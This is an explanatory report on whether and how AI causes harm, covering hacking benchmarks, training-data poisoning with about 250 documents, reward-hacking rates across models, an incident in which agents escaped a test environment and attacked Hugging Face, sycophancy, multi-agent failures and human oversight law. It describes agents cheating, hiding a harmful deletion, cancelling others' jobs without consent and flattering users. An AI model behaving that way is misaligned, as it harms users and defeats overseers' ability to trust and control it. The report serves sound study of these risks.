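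Holbrook and Briggle, who study science policy, argue that the precautionary and proactionary principles differ less in policymaking than they appear to. Max More, who proposed the proactionary principle, allows restrictions on technologies whose harms are probable and severe, and weak versions of precaution let officials weigh costs. The two principles still conflict when evidence is scarce, because More would let development continue and a strong precautionary rule would stop it. For most uses of AI, a limited trial can supply the missing evidence. But no trial can safely test for a permanent loss of control. Restrictions to prevent one could be justified in time only if indirect evidence, such as models evading safeguards in experiments, could meet More's burden of proof.

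## Does more data and capability bring more harm?

People who call larger and more capable AI systems more dangerous may mean any of three things. Scale could make worse acts possible, as when a model becomes able to break into a bank's computers. It could make harmful acts more likely, as when a model trained on more of the internet repeats more of the abuse found there. Or it could make harmful acts harder to foresee, so that a developer releases a dangerous model without knowing it. There is strong evidence that worse acts become possible, but weak evidence that more capable models misbehave more often.

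### Worse acts become possible

Computer hacking is the clearest case. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real flaws in software. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the cyberattack material left in solved 90.5 percent, and the released version solved 81 percent.

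The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the new model's gain (9.5 of 57.2 points). Failures doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks, but a model that fails one task in five is still very useful to an attacker, who can usually try again or pick another target. Attackers could also use a rival open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which solved 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count.

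Removing the data probably had so little effect because hacking depends on skills that programmers want. Repairing a flaw requires understanding how a program works and what goes wrong in it, which also helps in exploiting the flaw. Moonshot kept those skills in its model, which scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Dangerous knowledge in biology may be easier to separate from useful knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did much worse on questions about such threats and about as well on other subjects, and they resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. They could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. Removing data offers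 less protection once a model can look facts up or work them out.

A high score on a hacking test does not mean that anyone has been harmed. But Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' security analyses point to criminals and government-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. It is harder to tell how many of those attacks would have failed without AI, because that requires comparing the attackers with similar people who did not have it.

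Hong and colleagues made such a comparison for laboratory biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and had them attempt a set of core tasks in a real laboratory. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the set, compared with about 7 percent of those without it. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

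In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because, according to Bengio and colleagues, their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The trial addresses this concern, and its results suggest that the models of that time did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers.

The trial is weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all. So few people finished that a standard statistical test would have detected a difference only if roughly 17 percent of the group with AI had succeeded, more than twice the other group's rate. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.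 The trial did not include trained biologists, who can make better use of good advice, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

### Hateful text in larger datasets

Training data is one reason scale might make harmful behaviour more likely. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two public collections of images and captions from the web: LAION-400M, with about 400 million pairs, and LAION-2B-en, with about 2.3 billion. Developers used such collections to train systems that connect pictures with words, including image generators. The researchers ran 16 million of the captions through a program that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, aggressive or aimed at a particular target, and flagged a caption if any of the three probabilities was above one half.

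They flagged 0.298 percent of captions in the smaller collection and 0.344 percent in the larger one. At those rates, the number of flagged captions would have grown from about 1.2 million to 8 million. Most of that growth comes from the collection's larger size, but the flagged share also rose by about 15 percent, or by 12 percent on the most cautious reading of the margins of error.

The makers of the collections had also loosened the filter that checked how closely each caption matched its image, lowering the minimum score for keeping a pair from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues name this as a possible cause. If they are right, the share of hateful captions rose because of a decision about quality that the makers could have made differently. Size and quality are hard to separate in practice, though, because a developer who wants much more data from the same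 web eventually has to accept worse pages. A later audit, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), found that screening out sexual images still left some of the hateful captions.

The effect on models was larger but less consistent. Birhane and colleagues tested two image-recognition models of the same design, one trained on each collection, on 597 standardised photographs of faces. For each face, the models had to choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels, such as "criminal" and the names of apes. The model trained on the smaller collection chose "human being" for 18.6 percent of the faces, and the one trained on the larger collection did so for 9.4 percent. The share of Black men labelled as criminals rose from 14 percent with the first model to 77.4 percent with the second, and the share of Black women rose from 21.2 to 41.3 percent.

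These results come from a single design, the largest for which both versions were available. A follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), covered 14 models and found the opposite in smaller designs, where the larger collection made the models less likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals. *DataComp* (2023), a project on how to choose training images, reports that its models labelled faces as non-human at most 0.1 percent of the time in any group. Its test included more human labels, so the figures are not directly comparable.

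All of these models are old, and none had the post-training that developers now use to suppress offensive answers. The audits show that more data can make a model's prejudices worse and that developers cannot rely on quantity to dilute bad examples. They do not show that more data always has this effect, because the filter and the model's design also affected the result.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

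An attacker may also poison the training data by planting documents that teach a model a hidden response to a particular phrase, called a trigger. The model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, a larger dataset is safer, because the attacker must plant many more documents to reach the same percentage.

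In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. No attack succeeded with 100 documents, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

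The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If the attack had required 0.1 percent of the data, a share earlier researchers had used, the attacker would have needed about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

The same pattern held in post-training. Souly and colleagues taught models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and a hundredfold increase in clean examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. More data therefore seems to make this kind of attack easier, because the attacker's work stays about the same while a larger collection offers more places to hide the poisoned documents.

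It is less clear how much damage an attacker could do to a finished frontier model. Making a model produce gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and teaching it more complicated behaviour might take more documents. In one set of experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a hidden response, but the researchers did not test whether such responses would survive realistic post-training. Their largest model was also small by current standards, since Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many parameters. One advantage for defenders is that the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

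### Do more capable models misbehave more often?

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how models behave. It includes a test of how often agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. Cheating here means getting credit for a task through an unintended shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

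Across 25 scenarios, the 20 models cheated in anywhere from 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated least, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most. Some of the other results were as follows:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
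| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Several of the strongest models cheated least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if capability by itself caused cheating. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for the newer Opus 5.5. The margins of error are wide enough (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5) to leave the exact order of the leading models uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large for them to explain. A more serious concern is that the low rates may not hold outside the test, since models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Faisal adds that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

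Models cheat more on some kinds of work than on others. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers difficult cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must break into a simulated computer system to find hidden text while following certain rules. All five models it analysed, from OpenAI and Anthropic, broke the rules in some attempts. Later models from the same companies did best in Gray Swan's test. AISI found that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and concluded that a developer's training methods have a large influence on it.

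Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks, with and without a warning against cheating. The strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more after a warning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found at least one, from Anthropic's Claude family, that never took them. Capability therefore does not seem to make cheating unavoidable, but developers have not found a reliable way to prevent it on hard tasks.

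In the most serious known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that, according to OpenAI's investigation, the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time for tasks that may have been impossible. Two outside research groups supplemented OpenAI's investigation with their own.

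This suggests that capability could indirectly lead to more misbehaviour. People give stronger models harder tasks, more time and less supervision, and models seem most likely to cheat under those conditions. A weaker model might have been just as likely to try to attack Hugging Face, but it would probably have failed.

Harm can also rise while the rate of misbehaviour falls. Expected harm is the number of tasks, times the share in which the model misbehaves, times the average damage per case. Suppose people give an older model 1,000 tasks a day and it cheats on 10 percent of them, or 100 tasks. If its successor cheats on only 1 percent but is so useful that people give it 50,000 tasks a day, it will cheat on 500. Each case could also do more damage, because people trust the successor with more important systems. AISI similarly warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating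 stays constant, since more capable models may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect.

Nobody has good figures for this total. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and engaged in some deception. The list proves that such behaviour occurs, but it cannot show whether agents are getting better or worse, because the number of tasks that went well is unknown and people find more cases when they look harder.

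Faisal reports that, in research Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A developer who tolerates shortcuts because the model still scores well could therefore be encouraging worse behavior elsewhere.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Developers would find it harder to prepare for dangerous abilities that appeared suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) argued that some abilities do appear this way. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. For example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do simple arithmetic, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If the ability to carry out a cyberattack emerged in the same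 way, tests of one model would give little warning about the next.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. More than 92 percent of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring methods that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the three researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give an answer with one wrong digit more credit than a completely wrong one, the improvement looked smooth.

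Suppose, for example, that a task has ten steps, that any mistake ruins it, and that a mistake at one step does not affect the chance of a mistake at another. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes the task with probability p^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
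| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 50 to 70 percent increases success on the whole task by less than 3 points, while raising it from 80 to 99 percent increases success by about 80 points. Someone who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even though the model had improved steadily. Early progress is even harder to see in a small test. At 70 percent accuracy, an evaluator who ran the task 20 times would have a 56 percent chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

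The calculation supports Schaeffer and his colleagues on prediction, because an evaluator who scored each step could have predicted the leap. The leap can still be harmful, because many dangerous acts succeed only if every step does, just as a burglar who gets through nine of ten locked doors steals nothing. For those acts, the whole-task score is the one that matters, and it does rise quickly.

Later research has narrowed the dispute without settling it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power, which shows that some abilities are predictable. But Du and colleagues found in 2024 that models did no better than guessing on certain tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a particular value, even with scoring methods that gave partial credit. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed earlier results in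 *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Scoring seems to explain many of the jumps but not all of them, and broad averages seem easier to predict than any one ability.

The original dispute was also about the scale of pretraining, which is no longer the main source of new abilities. Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, about as many as its predecessor. Its hacking score rose from 33 to 81 percent even after Moonshot removed the cyberattack material, whereas someone forecasting from size alone would have expected little change.

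Scoring each step can give a warning only if evaluators know which task to worry about and what its steps are. Evaluators often know this for established dangers, such as particular kinds of cyberattack, and a regulator could then base a capability threshold on accuracy at each step. If the regulator instead waited until a model completed the ten-step task one time in ten, accuracy on each step would already be about 80 percent, and another 15 points would be enough for the model to succeed more than half the time.

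## How can a system score better while people end up worse off?

An AI system can harm people by doing what it was trained to do, without any attack, disobeyed instruction or accident. Suppose a video site trains its recommendation system to keep people watching. If anxious and angry people watch for longer, the system will learn to recommend videos that upset them, although nobody at the company wants this. Viewing time will increase as a result, but the viewers will be worse off.

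Viewing time is a proxy objective in this example. Social scientists call the problem Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too pessimistic as a general rule. Universities that select students by exam results tend to get better students, even though exams are imperfect. Selecting by a proxy can help up to a point, and mathematicians have worked out some of what determines that point.

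### When a better score stops helping

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a score as the sum of an option's true value and an error. Suppose the video site's system picks the highest-scoring video from a list. True value and error are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation (a measure of spread) 1.

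With 10 videos, the highest score averages about 2.18. True value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the expected true value is 1.09. With 1,000 videos, the highest score averages 4.58 and the expected true value is 2.29. A video picked at random would be worth 0 on average. Half of the apparent gain is error, but viewers still benefit from selecting from more videos.

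Now suppose that one video in 1,000 has an error so large that it outweighs everything else in the score, perhaps because a misleading title gets everyone to click. These errors differ greatly in size and have nothing to do with how good the video is. If the list contains any such videos, the system picks the one with the largest error, and its expected true value is 0. In a third version, the videos with huge errors are also harmful, with a true value of −5, because the things that upset viewers also keep them watching. The expected true value of the chosen video is then as follows:

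| Videos on the list | Normal errors | Rare huge errors | Rare huge errors, all in harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 | −2.32 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −5.00 |

Viewers gain in all three versions when the list grows from 10 to 100 videos. A company that tested its system only on lists of up to 100 would have no warning of what happens at 1,000.

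Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, stricter selection eventually brings the expected true value back to its starting average. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, the expected true value keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a worst case in which the chance of an extreme error depends on the true value, and the true value can fall without limit even though the errors average zero.

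A proxy can do harm even if it closely tracks the true goal beforehand. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a score that correlates 0.99 with the true goal can become counterproductive once a system selects more narrowly than the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

This problem arises in language models because developers often train them to score well on a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers usually also penalise the language model for behaving too differently from how it did before this training. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can get an arbitrarily high score despite this penalty while being no more useful than before.

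Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring. But the larger model had only 7 billion parameters, and the proof that light-tailed errors are safe requires the errors to be independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that dependence does not change the nature of the effect if both the true value and the error are light-tailed. The main danger therefore seems to come from rare answers or videos that earn extreme scores for bad reasons.

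### Predictions that change what they predict

The list of videos in this example stays the same whatever the system picks, but in practice a system's outputs often change the data it learns from next. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

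Suppose, for example, that 20 percent of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. The bank charges them more interest as their predicted default rate rises, and the extra interest adds a quarter of that predicted rate to the share who default.

1. The bank trains its first model on old loans at the ordinary rate. The model predicts that 20 percent will default, the bank raises the interest rate, and 25 percent default.
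2. The bank retrains the model on the new loans. The model predicts 25 percent, the bank raises the rate again, and 26.25 percent default.

The model's error has fallen from 5 percentage points to 1.25. If the bank keeps retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 26.7 percent (20 / (1 − 0.25)). The model then has no error, but nearly 7 more borrowers in every 100 default than would at the ordinary interest rate. The bank could discover this by charging a random sample of the group the ordinary rate, but it has little reason to check while the model's predictions are accurate.

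Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it has caused would leave it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, including that outcomes do not react too strongly to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of methods that learn continuously.

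Stability is convenient for the bank but does not mean that borrowers are well off. Choosing the model with the lowest error after its predictions have taken effect would not help them either. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends on the prediction, and the model with the lowest error exaggerates more than the stable one because extreme predictions push the coin towards one side, making it easier to predict. Performative predictions can also do good, as when police patrol a place where a model predicts crime and their presence deters it.

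### Engagement and flattery

Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply to them, share them or linger on them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this proxy with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the ten posts that the algorithm put first for each user and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the posts in random order.

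The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Readers liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall (by 0.06) but liked its political posts less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the site. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for readers' preferences on most posts but a bad one on political posts.

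It is less clear that the algorithm did lasting harm. Milli and colleagues measured people's feelings right after reading. They also cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups. Those experiments could not detect whether ranking had changed what people chose to post.

Asking users what they want doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because posts by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side disappeared. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences are a proxy too, and following them might reduce people's exposure to opposing views.

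In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had begun training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

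OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction. No test before release measured flattery. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

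This resembles the last column of the table, because a harmful trait itself raised the score. The quick withdrawal also supports the case for trial and error, though flattery is easy to notice once millions of people encounter it. The company might have taken much longer to notice a model that was only slightly too agreeable.

Competition for customers or votes could have the same effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, all played by another AI model, chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou trained the writers on the winning versions and, in one method, on the audience's comments as well. A third model then checked new messages for false or misleading claims. With the method that used comments, the results were:

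| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

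Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model made up the claim that a watch case was silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

Most of the increases are small, but they would add up across a market. Qwen's increase would mean about 31,000 more misleading posts per million on social media. However, the link with competitive success is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. Llama's posts won more attention while becoming more accurate, so training for approval can teach a model to mislead but does not always do so.

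### Many agents acting at once

An agent may serve its own user well and still leave everyone worse off, because some of the harm from its choices falls on other users. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 GPT agents chose between two roads after receiving a tip about which to take. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, most agents crowded onto the other road. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched.

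People reacted differently from the agents. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistake together, so testing one agent would not reveal the traffic jam.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a fully booked clinic, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes. There was never enough for everyone to get all they wanted. In all four settings, the teams produced worse results for the group than the single agent did, even when the agents could exchange messages.

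With the computing budget, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for a single Opus 5 agent. Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that acted fell from 82 to 25 percent. GPT and Qwen agents also often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. The group usually scored higher when they did, so even a measure of total value can hide actions that users would object to.

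Better rules solved much of the problem. In the clinic, an agent had to fit an urgent patient in by a deadline and rebook whoever lost their appointment. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. A clinic can impose such rules on its own booking system, but there may be nobody to set them when strangers' agents meet on an open website.

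Agents working towards a shared goal can fail too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no software could do both. Some agents worked alone, and others in teams of one manager and eight programmers.

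When the agents were Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The team's software saved money by sending more of the sick patients home. On a second task, which was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap between team and single agent was only 3 points, the smallest of the five models tested. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable its members are or how one of them behaves alone.

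Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes a problem is someone else's job. Team members tested the finished software less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours explained 84 percent of the sepsis gap, but less of the gap on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Results improved most consistently when the manager wrote a safety specification and made one agent responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any part of it. All the models were Anthropic's Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

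### Using more AI than is good for everyone

People's own choices about AI could also add up badly. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, presents an economic model of workers who let AI answer questions that they would otherwise have investigated themselves. They finish sooner but get less practice at solving unfamiliar problems. Battu calls this ability adaptive capacity and measures it on a scale from 0 to 1. It changes over time according to this equation:

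dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here z is adaptive capacity and s is how much people explore for themselves. The first term is the capacity they build by exploring, and the second is the capacity they lose through routine work. The constants η and ρ set the rates of gain and loss. Battu makes γ greater than 1 because people who have lost most of their capacity also lack the mentors and habits they need to rebuild it. Exploration falls as AI use rises, according to s = s₀ − αa, where s₀ is exploration without AI, a is AI use from 0 to 1, and α is how strongly AI replaces exploration.

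With Battu's illustrative values, capacity settles at 0.95 if people use no AI and at 0.71 if a is 0.5. If a stays above 0.58, people lose capacity faster than they can rebuild it, and it declines towards zero. Giving up AI might not undo the damage, because if capacity has fallen below about 0.05 by then, it keeps declining unless someone pays for retraining.

Workers may accept this risk because they get the immediate benefit of AI but only part of the benefit of their own adaptive capacity. Colleagues also benefit from that capacity, for example when an experienced engineer explains how she found a fault. Because of this externality, each worker uses more AI than would be best for everyone.

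The result depends on AI replacing exploration. If a system instead suggests competing explanations and makes the user weigh them, it could increase exploration, and by the same logic people would use it too little. Battu did not fit his model to data, so it shows how overuse could happen but is not evidence that it is happening. He suggests giving two groups of workers the same AI with different interfaces, one that answers immediately and one that first asks for the user's diagnosis. Researchers could later test both groups on unfamiliar problems without AI.

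### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of argument to the whole of society in 2025. They call their scenario gradual disempowerment, because people lose influence over the economy, government and culture without any sudden takeover by AI. *Position* argues that these institutions have served human interests only because they needed human participation. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions could keep growing without serving human interests.

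Economic growth is a proxy for welfare that has worked fairly well because much of the income went to people as wages. A company that replaces its staff with AI may be acting sensibly, and one that refuses may lose to its competitors. As people earn less, they also have less power to resist further replacement. Making each AI system obey its owner would not prevent this, since an obedient system would still help its company cut jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

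Critics think the argument does not establish its conclusion. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials. But if AI systems do what these people want, it is unclear why they would compete so hard that they lost power too. Other critics expect markets and voters to counteract the loss of power. People could own shares in AI companies, governments could tax the profits and distribute the money, and a large majority of voters could change the law.

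Democracies have made corrections of this kind before, such as limiting factory hours and creating public pensions. But workers could strike then, and governments needed their taxes. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing workers. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So strong institutions may survive even when a government no longer needs its people's labour.

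The scenario also requires AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress continues, voters would probably find it easier to get a share of AI profits while companies and governments still depend on their work.

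## Does human oversight prevent harm?

In several of these examples, an attentive person could have limited the damage. A loan officer might have noticed that the bank's higher interest rates were causing defaults, and managers at the video site might have asked whether viewers were getting angrier. Harm often happens partly because nobody is checking the system, as legislators who require human oversight usually assume. But adding people to check it fails to prevent harm more often than these legislators expect.

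### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

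The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what an overseer must be able to do. A recruiter who oversees a ranking system, for example, must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its scores correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers must also be able to override a result and stop the system, according to the summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that the employer has to choose someone with the competence, training and authority for the job.

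Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment took effect six days earlier and postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery.

The article describes what overseers should be able to do but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Even if a provider supplied a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, the recruiter could still approve nearly every bad ranking.

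### How well people check algorithms

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined whether people can do what such rules expect of them. Green reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 relied on officials' discretion to depart from the machine's advice, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

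An agency can satisfy a rule that only requires human involvement by having a clerk click "approve". Rules that let people override the algorithm give them a real choice, but they often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly rejected algorithms' advice, often to jail defendants whom the algorithms had recommended releasing, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

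None of the seven policies that called for meaningful involvement defined it precisely. Several suggested explaining the algorithm's reasoning to the overseer, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, so making overseers aware of the bias, as Article 14 requires, may not help much.

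Part of the difficulty is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Still, Green cites one evaluation in which child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

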